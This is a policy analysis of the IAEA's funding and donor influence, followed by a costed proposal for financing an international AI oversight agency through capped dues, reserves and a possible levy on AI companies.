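Iraq was an unusually favourable case for independence. Inspectors could visit the sites, several powerful governments opposed the American position, and the dispute drew worldwide attention. A less prominent judgement, such as how firmly to word a paragraph about an unexplained uranium particle, would be easier to soften. In a mathematical model by Malis, Rosendorff and Smith (2026), an organisation's staff "shade" their recommendations to suit powerful states. They shade less when the organisation is more expert, but powerful states also benefit less from a very expert organisation and will leave if it becomes too expert.

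The model supports the view that technical skill protected the IAEA in 2003, when its staff could show that the Niger documents were forgeries. But a model can only show that such incentives make sense. The United States has stayed in the IAEA for more than two decades since the Iraq findings, so it evidently still valued inspections even when it disliked the results.

Fukushima provides another test, because two large payers wanted opposite answers. Japan planned to release treated water from the damaged plant into the sea, and China strongly objected. In July 2023 the IAEA concluded that the plan was consistent with international safety standards. China's dues were nearly twice Japan's in 2024, but Japan gave about 12 times as much extrabudgetary money. Either conclusion would have suited a large payer, so the match with Japan's wishes proves very little by itself. The measurements are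 better evidence, because other countries' laboratories can check them. Carlson and Tilemann note that the Agency has confirmed that the discharges remain well below regulatory and operational limits.

### Is late payment bullying?

Carlson and Tilemann call the American and Chinese delays in paying dues "bullying" and say the delays could unduly influence the Agency's programmes and priorities. Bullying normally means using pressure to get something, but they do not identify a decision that either country changed.

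Delays can disrupt the Agency without steering it. If the Secretariat postpones training courses because it has no cash, late payment has changed what the Agency does. Unless the late payer wanted fewer training courses, though, the change is accidental. To show steering, a critic would need evidence of several things:

- The late payer wanted a particular decision, and the Secretariat or other members knew it.
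- Earlier drafts or statements pointed towards a different decision.
- The change came after the delay and brought the outcome closer to what the payer wanted.
- Votes, a general lack of money or new information do not explain the change equally well.

A payment soon after a decision, or testimony from officials, would strengthen the case that a donor influenced it. The American suspension of 1982 over Israel's credentials meets this standard.

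The best recent candidate for donor influence is the 2027 budget, for which the Secretariat proposed a freeze a few months after the cash shortage of late 2025. It may have hoped that a modest request would encourage the largest payers to settle their bills. However, members had just refused a price adjustment for 2026, so an experienced budget office could have predicted another refusal without any threat. The first explanation would be more convincing if an internal draft from before the shortage included an adjustment for 2027.

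American behaviour in 2025 also fits poorly with a campaign aimed at the IAEA. The legal scholar Jacob Katz Cogan found in *The Trump Administration Signals Major Reevaluation of U.S. Engagement with International Organizations* (2025) that the account from which the United States pays many of its dues had not changed since January 2025. The delay therefore affected many organisations at once. In its budget request for 2026, the administration proposed cutting that account by more than 80% and paying nothing to the UN regular budget, but it kept the IAEA among the organisations it considered useful for American security.

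Being on that list could be enough to influence the Secretariat. Cogan describes an administration that uses money to make organisations drop work it dislikes and shrink to what it regards as their original missions. Devex's *Money Matters* reports that President Trump later announced a withdrawal from 66 international organisations, including 31 UN groups. Grossi could see what happens to organisations that lose American favour without being threatened himself. Looser earmarks would not reduce this pressure, because a donor that has left does not need to attach conditions.

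The charge that the two countries have bullied the Agency into particular decisions is so far unproven. They have, however, imposed costs on it and acquired a means of pressure, whether or not they intended to. China's case is especially hard to judge because there is little public evidence of why it pays late or what it might want in return.

### Checks on the published accounts

A biased finding leaves no trace in financial accounts. To judge findings, one has to compare them with later evidence, as investigators did in Iraq. But the IAEA's budgets, financial statements and annual reports contain enough information for an outsider to look for influence over priorities:

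- Calculate how much the other donors would have to add if the largest one left, both for all extrabudgetary money and for individual funds where the accounts list donors.
- Compare each programme's share of the regular budget with its share of all money. Use actual spending once the accounts are available.
- Follow the unfunded activities from the plan to the accounts, and see which ones donors chose. If the same kinds of work go without money year after year, ask whether the members also considered them unimportant.
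- Look for large reserves next to projects that cannot start. Then check how much of the reserve is already committed, since money for next year's work is not evidence of steering.
- Compare what donors pay in support costs with what the Agency spends on supporting their projects. If dues cover a growing gap, gifts are redirecting compulsory money too.
- Set changes in a large payer's unpaid dues beside the budget decisions of the same year. A match is only a reason to look for drafts and witnesses, because the accounts do not explain why a member has not paid.

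## Designing the finances of an international AI agency

The founders of an international AI agency could avoid several of the IAEA's financial problems by agreeing on funding rules before any government had a stake in them. Published proposals for such an agency would not help them much, because they describe its powers in some detail but contain little about who would pay for it and rarely state an amount.

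### Money in the published proposals

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, considered an agency that could set safety standards, monitor dangerous systems, investigate incidents and verify that states keep their obligations. The report did not recommend creating one yet, partly because governments had shown little appetite for "an expensive new organization". It did not estimate the expense or suggest how members might divide it. It preferred a small AI office inside the UN Secretariat, which could borrow staff from other UN bodies and use funding procedures that members had already negotiated. That would save time but tie the office to a UN budget that members cut by about 7% for 2026.

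The UN proposals that deal with money are mostly about helping poorer countries use AI. The advisory body suggested a global fund that would take cash and in-kind contributions from governments and companies and give both seats on its board. In 2025 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, set out voluntary ways to finance this help. Contributions from governments and philanthropies would form the "backbone", and donors would sit on the steering committee, according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. He returned to the idea in a February 2026 article, *Call for a Global Fund on artificial intelligence*. The fund would resemble the IAEA's technical cooperation more than its safeguards, and would not pay for inspectors.

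A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, includes a clause on dues. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban the largest AI training runs and require monitoring of every cluster of more than 16 leading chips. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. The members of an Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would fund the regular budget through compulsory contributions. They would decide their own shares, and both would have to agree on the budget. The clause does not suggest an amount.

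This arrangement is simple and lets the governments that pay decide the budget. But if each paid half of a €400 million budget, either could withhold €200 million or block the whole budget by refusing to agree to it. The draft reduces this danger by letting both countries run their own checks alongside the agency's, so some verification would continue if the agency ran out of money. But other countries would then depend on the two leading AI powers to report on each other.

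Research on verifying AI agreements has concentrated on what is technically possible. Estimates of an inspectorate's yearly cost are hard to find, but the research gives some idea of what would be expensive. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) looks at a cryptographic method for proving which AI model a computer has run. The proof took 803 seconds for each token, or fragment of text, that the model produced. The same type of chip could normally produce 668 tokens per second, so the proof needed roughly 500,000 times as much computing.

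For now, people would have to do much of the checking. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuous physical access to the chips at first. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) warns that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, could make verification much harder. An agency's costs could therefore rise quickly after its members had fixed the budget.

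The UN's scientific panel on AI has already had to look for donors. Its 40 experts assess research and do not regulate or inspect anyone. The General Assembly asked Secretary-General Guterres to support the panel "within existing resources". When a reporter pointed out that the UN had none, he answered that there would be many ways to find funding (*Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*). The donors were Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. In the panel's first report, its secretariat acknowledged that the panel could not have done its work without them (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

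*UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) points out that the report named the panel's donors but gave no amounts or conditions. It does not claim that the donors have captured the panel, but it recommends pooled or ring-fenced contributions so that nobody can link one government's gift to a particular piece of work. Panel members must disclose conflicts of interest, according to the UN's *FAQ*, but Tucker and colleagues found no individual declarations in the report. The members are unpaid, according to AEI's *Towards consensus on AI science and governance*. Modest gifts can support a panel that produces reports, but they could not sustain an agency with inspectors at data centres every day.

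Governments may soon have to consider how to finance an international AI agency. On 23 November 2026 Guterres asked them to develop a framework within a year for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). They could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that accountability must reach the companies that build AI, as it does in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

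Guterres does not appear to have said who would pay for the oversight. The summit in Barbados where he made the first appeal asked for money for AI capacity in developing countries, not for oversight. IAEA members need most of a year to agree on an ordinary budget, so a framework due in a year would need work on its finances from the start.

### Payers who are also inspected

The IAEA's two largest payers are nuclear-weapon states. They accept inspections only at facilities they choose to offer, so most of the inspections they pay for take place in other countries. At an AI agency, the largest payers would probably also be the most inspected. The UN panel cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers and China 15%. If inspections were distributed in proportion to computing power, nine out of ten would take place in these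 two countries. Their companies also develop almost all the leading general-purpose models.

Governments would have different incentives to pay an AI agency than they have to pay the IAEA. When the United States pays the IAEA late, it weakens inspections in other countries, and it mostly wants those inspections. If it paid an AI agency late, it would weaken inspections of its own companies, and those companies might lobby Congress to withhold the money even if the president supported the agency.

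Heavily inspected countries can pay reliably. Japan has one of the largest nuclear industries under IAEA safeguards, and it pays its dues in full and on time. At the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the United States was for years the largest payer and one of the most inspected countries, because it had a large stockpile to destroy. It finished destroying the stockpile in 2023. When it failed to pay in full in 2026, the heaviest inspections had already ended, so a wish to avoid them probably does not explain the shortfall.

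These examples are only partly reassuring. Japan wanted to show that it had no weapons programme, and the United States had already decided to give up its chemical weapons. Neither government had to let inspectors into an industry it considered vital to its economy and its military strength.

Each of the two AI powers would also be paying for inspections of the other. If one withheld payment and inspections fell in both countries, it would lose information about its rival. That should discourage non-payment as long as the government values this information more than the chance to hide its own work. The incentive to pay would be weakest for a country that believed it was ahead, or that could learn enough through its own intelligence services.

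The founders could strengthen the incentive to pay with a rule that, when money is short, the agency cuts inspections last in countries that have not paid. A government could then not escape inspection by withholding its contribution. Other members would dislike losing services because of another country's debt, so the agency would need an adequate reserve to cover the shortfall.

### Six ways to pay

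International organisations already use most of the obvious methods. The ratings in the table are judgements about how each would work for an AI agency.

| Source of money | Existing model | Predictability | Independence | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dues by national income | UN, IAEA, OPCW | Good for the amount, poor for the date | Good with a low cap | High |
| Dues by activity | Civil aviation, shipping | Fair | Poor, because one country dominates | Low |
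| Fees from users | Intellectual property | Good if governments require the service | Fair | Low at first |
| Charges to the inspected party | OPCW, for weapons destruction | Fair | Fair with a flat charge | Moderate |
| Endowment | Seed collections | Good | High | Low |
| Gifts | Climate panel, UN panel on AI | Poor | Poor if earmarked | High |

**Dues by national income** would be the easiest to negotiate, because governments could copy the UN scale, as the IAEA largely does. They would also make every member, including those with no AI industry, help pay for safety that benefits them all. The agency would know how much its members owed each year but not when they would pay.

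The OPCW divides most of its costs in this way, and in November 2026 it ran short of money. Its Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that a quarter of its €83 million annual budget was missing. The main reason was missing American payments, and the OPCW might have to stop work on destroying banned munitions in Syria, according to Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*. Dallafior said she had ordered every branch of the secretariat to suspend operational activities from 1 December and review the plans for 2027, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *禁止化學武器組織總幹事：財務陷入困境 可能自12月1日起暫停部分工作* (2026). The United States had also halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons, according to Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*.

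The United States was probably not the only country behind. The shortfall, a quarter of €83 million, was about €21 million. If the United States is assessed 22% of the budget, as at the UN, it was billed about €18 million. The Washington Post reported in October that it had paid a fifth of its bill, which would leave nearly €15 million owed by the United States and about €6 million by other members. A different scale of assessments would have prevented the shortage only if it had charged the United States much less. A larger reserve would have given the OPCW time to wait for the money or plan its cuts.

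**Dues by activity** would charge countries according to their share of the industry. The International Civil Aviation Organization weights national income and wealth at 75% in its scale and each country's share of air transport at 25%. If an AI agency applied those weights to the UN scale and the panel's figures for computing power, the United States would owe 35% of the dues (0.75 × 22 + 0.25 × 75) and China 19%. If computing power alone decided the scale, the United States would owe 75%, and no plausible reserve could replace its payments for long.

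A cap of 22% would remove most of the difference, because the United States already reaches that level when shares are based on national income. The activity measure would then mainly shift costs among the other members. It would also give governments a reason to underreport their chips, which is what inspectors would be trying to detect.

The activity on which dues are based can also move between countries. The International Maritime Organization bases its dues mainly on the tonnage of each country's merchant fleet. Panama and Liberia are among its largest payers because foreign owners register ships there. They can afford the dues, since they earn money from the registrations. AI companies might likewise build data centres in countries that offered them a good deal, and the agency would then have to revise its scale of dues often.

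**Fees from users** provide more than 90% of the World Intellectual Property Organization's income. Most come from companies and inventors who pay to apply for patents in many countries at once. An AI agency would have no comparable service to sell unless governments required companies to get its certificate before releasing a powerful model. If 50 models a year needed a certificate, the agency would have to charge €8 million for each one to raise €400 million.

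A fee for certificates can also tempt the examiner to please the customer. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the securities they sold, and the banks could switch to a more generous agency. An AI agency with a monopoly would not face that competition, but it should still charge for the examination whatever the result and keep the fee income away from the staff who make the decision. Fees could become useful after governments agree on compulsory testing, but they could not pay for the agency's first years.

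The OPCW supplements its ordinary dues with **charges to the inspected party**. Countries with chemical weapons must pay for verification of the weapons' storage and destruction, while the regular budget covers routine inspections of the chemical industry. It seems fair for a country that built the weapons to pay, but this income declines as the stockpiles shrink.

Governments could charge the operators of large AI data centres for permanent monitoring. As with charging for IAEA inspections, the objection is that a fee gives the inspected party a reason to resist extra visits. A flat yearly charge for each site would largely avoid this, because extra visits would cost the operator nothing. The agency would still need dues to fund the search for undeclared sites, because it cannot charge their operators until it finds them.

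**An endowment** would protect the agency from late payers altogether. The Crop Trust supports collections of seeds and other plant material with the returns on an endowment of several hundred million dollars. An AI agency that spent 4% of its endowment a year would need €10 billion to finance an annual budget of €400 million. Governments, which often struggle to pay one year's dues on time, would have to pay 25 years' worth in advance. Members would also no longer be able to correct a badly performing agency by withholding money.

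**Gifts** are the easiest money to raise quickly, but they are also the easiest to lose. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which depends on a voluntary trust fund, wrote to governments in July 2025 to ask for more. Its secretariat also reduced travel and froze a vacant post (IPCC, 2026). An AI agency could accept gifts for training and for helping poorer countries, but it would be wise to copy the IAEA's rule against using them for inspections and to limit earmarks, which other organisations have found expensive to administer.

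The World Health Organization (WHO) has been trying to reduce its dependence on voluntary contributions. By 2020 dues provided less than a fifth of its income, and donors had earmarked most of the rest. In 2022 its members agreed to raise dues in steps to half of its core budget by about 2030. They approved a 20% increase in 2023 and another in 2025, for a combined increase of 44%.

This is encouraging because it shows governments will sometimes accept much higher dues when they can see the effects of depending on donors. But the United States left the WHO in January 2026, and the organisation had already cut its planned budget for 2026–2027 by about a fifth. Higher dues protect an organisation from donors who change their priorities, but not from the loss of a large member. The WHO also took decades to reach this point, so an AI agency would do better to start with dues than with gifts it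 plans to replace later.

### A budget of €400 million

A budget of €400 million for the agency would be slightly smaller than the IAEA's regular budget and almost five times the OPCW's. This figure and the numbers of staff and sites below are only illustrative.

| Item | Assumption | € million |
|---|---|---|
| AI specialists | 200 people at €500,000 | 100 |
| Inspectors at data centres | 500 people at €150,000 | 75 |
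| Other staff | 700 people at €150,000 | 105 |
| Computing, equipment, travel and buildings | | 120 |
| Total | | 400 |

The 500 inspectors could staff 50 sites day and night, with two people on duty at each. Keeping one post filled around the clock takes about five people, allowing for leave and training, so each site needs ten. Monitoring would cost €1.5 million a year per site. With 150 sites, the agency would need 1,500 inspectors and another €150 million, which is more than it has for all its computing, equipment, travel and buildings. Governments could save a lot of money by making operators concentrate their chips in fewer places, as Scher and colleagues propose.

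The 200 specialists would make up a seventh of the staff and take more than a third of the salary budget. They would test models and judge whether a company's explanation of its work was credible, so the agency would have to compete for them with AI companies, many of which pay their best researchers far more than €500,000. Paying the specialists €150,000 each instead of €500,000 would save €70 million, but the agency might not be able to hire them.

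Ordinary UN salary scales are too low for such pay. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund set their own salaries outside the UN's common system, and an AI agency could do the same. It could also borrow experts from companies at no charge, but those experts might have to assess their own employers. Governments have fewer experts to lend, and both the United States and China would want to know who had access to their companies' secrets.

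High salaries would make a budget tied to consumer prices even less suitable than it is at the IAEA. Suppose specialists' pay rises by 20% in a year and all other costs rise by 2%. The agency then needs another €26 million. Zero real growth based on 2% inflation would give it €8 million, leaving it €18 million short. At the new rate of pay, it would have to lose 30 of its 200 specialists to stay within the budget.

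A better formula would treat specialists' pay, other prices and the number of monitored sites separately. It should also use estimates checked by someone outside the agency, since governments have long distrusted the IAEA's own estimates of its needs. Members could still refuse to apply the formula, as the IAEA's members did for 2026, but they would at least have to discuss what work the agency would stop doing.

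The founders would then have to decide the largest share any one country may pay. The next table uses the current UN rates of 22% for the United States and 20% for China, and assumes that all UN members join. When a lower cap reduces the two largest bills, the other members pay the difference.

| Cap on any payer | United States | China | All others | Increase for others | Gap if the largest payer is absent for a year |
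|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | €88m | €80m | €232m | | €88m |
| 15% | €60m | €60m | €280m | 21% | €60m |
| 10% | €40m | €40m | €320m | 38% | €40m |

A cap of 15% looks like a reasonable compromise. The United States and China would pay the same amount, which the two rivals might accept more easily than arguing over who is richer. Canada's bill would rise from €10.2 million to €12.3 million. This is unfair to Canada by the usual standard of capacity to pay, but Canada would get an agency less vulnerable to damage by any one government. A cap of 10% would reduce the gap by only another €20 million and add another €1.8 million to Canada's bill.

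With a 15% cap, the agency would need €60 million in reserve to replace its largest payer for a year. It should also hold at least a month's spending, or €33 million, because other members will pay late too. The total, €93 million, is 2.8 months' spending, while the IAEA's reserve covers about 12 days. The agency would need €153 million to cover a year in which neither the United States nor China paid.

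Building up the €93 million over five years would add almost 5% to members' dues in each of those years. The agency would be vulnerable until the reserve was full, so it would be better to fill it before inspections begin. Members would also have to agree on what happens once the reserve is empty. They could, for example, decide in advance to cover half the loss with cuts and half with higher dues. Under that rule, in a second year without the largest payer, the remaining members would pay 9% more and the agency would have to cut €30 million.

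### A levy on AI companies

AI companies could easily afford all of this. Fortune reported in October that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest a combined total of roughly $740 billion in 2026. A levy of 0.1% would raise $740 million, or about €640 million if a euro costs $1.16. A levy of 0.063% would raise €400 million. Not all of this investment is for AI, so a real levy would need a narrower base, such as spending on AI chips, and a somewhat higher rate.

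Some companies already pay an international organisation directly. Companies that receive large quantities of oil by sea pay into an international fund for victims of tanker spills, according to how much oil they receive. They pay because their governments have joined the treaty and made the payments compulsory. The United States has not joined and has its own fund.

That is a serious obstacle, because Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are all American. If they financed the whole agency, the US government could cut off all its income by forbidding the payments, whereas with dues capped at 15% it could cut off only 15%. A levy would have to include Chinese companies and others to be fair, but American companies would still pay most of it. The US government has also opposed international charges on other industries. In October 2025, under strong American pressure, governments postponed a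 vote on a plan to charge ships for their greenhouse gas emissions.

Supporters of a levy on AI companies have a good moral argument. The companies create the risks and earn the profits, so it is odd to ask taxpayers in Burundi to pay for inspections. A compulsory levy would also be safer than voluntary gifts from the companies, because a company could not threaten to stop paying when it disliked a finding. And it could raise enough money to hire people who would otherwise work for the industry.

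But the agency's income would then depend on the growth of the industry it was supposed to check. Suppose it discovered a danger so serious that governments halted the largest training runs, and investment fell by half. The agency would lose €200 million a year, just when it might have more to inspect than ever. Even honest staff could feel pressure not to recommend caution if they knew that doing so could put their jobs at risk.

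Companies could also use negotiations over the rate to gain influence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged drug companies fees since 1992 to help fund its reviews of new medicines. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, after the FDA and the industry have negotiated goals for how quickly the agency works. The fees have paid for more reviewers and faster decisions, which benefits both companies and patients. But they now provide nearly half of the FDA's budget, so the agency has a strong reason to reach an agreement with the companies it regulates. An AI agency might similarly promise quicker inspections when it should be taking more time.

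Governments could limit these risks by fixing the levy rate in the treaty, keeping companies off the governing board and setting the budget independently of levy revenue. They would also have to avoid the model of the proposed global fund for AI, in which companies could both contribute and help govern. These rules would reduce the companies' bargaining power, but the agency would still lose revenue whenever investment fell.

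For this reason dues are the better source for inspections and findings, even though governments pay them late. A levy would be more useful for filling the reserve. Governments would need to collect €93 million (about $108 million) once, or 0.015% of what the four companies planned to invest in 2026. Washington might accept a single payment more readily than a permanent international tax. The agency would have the money before it inspected anyone, so the companies could not threaten to withhold it later.
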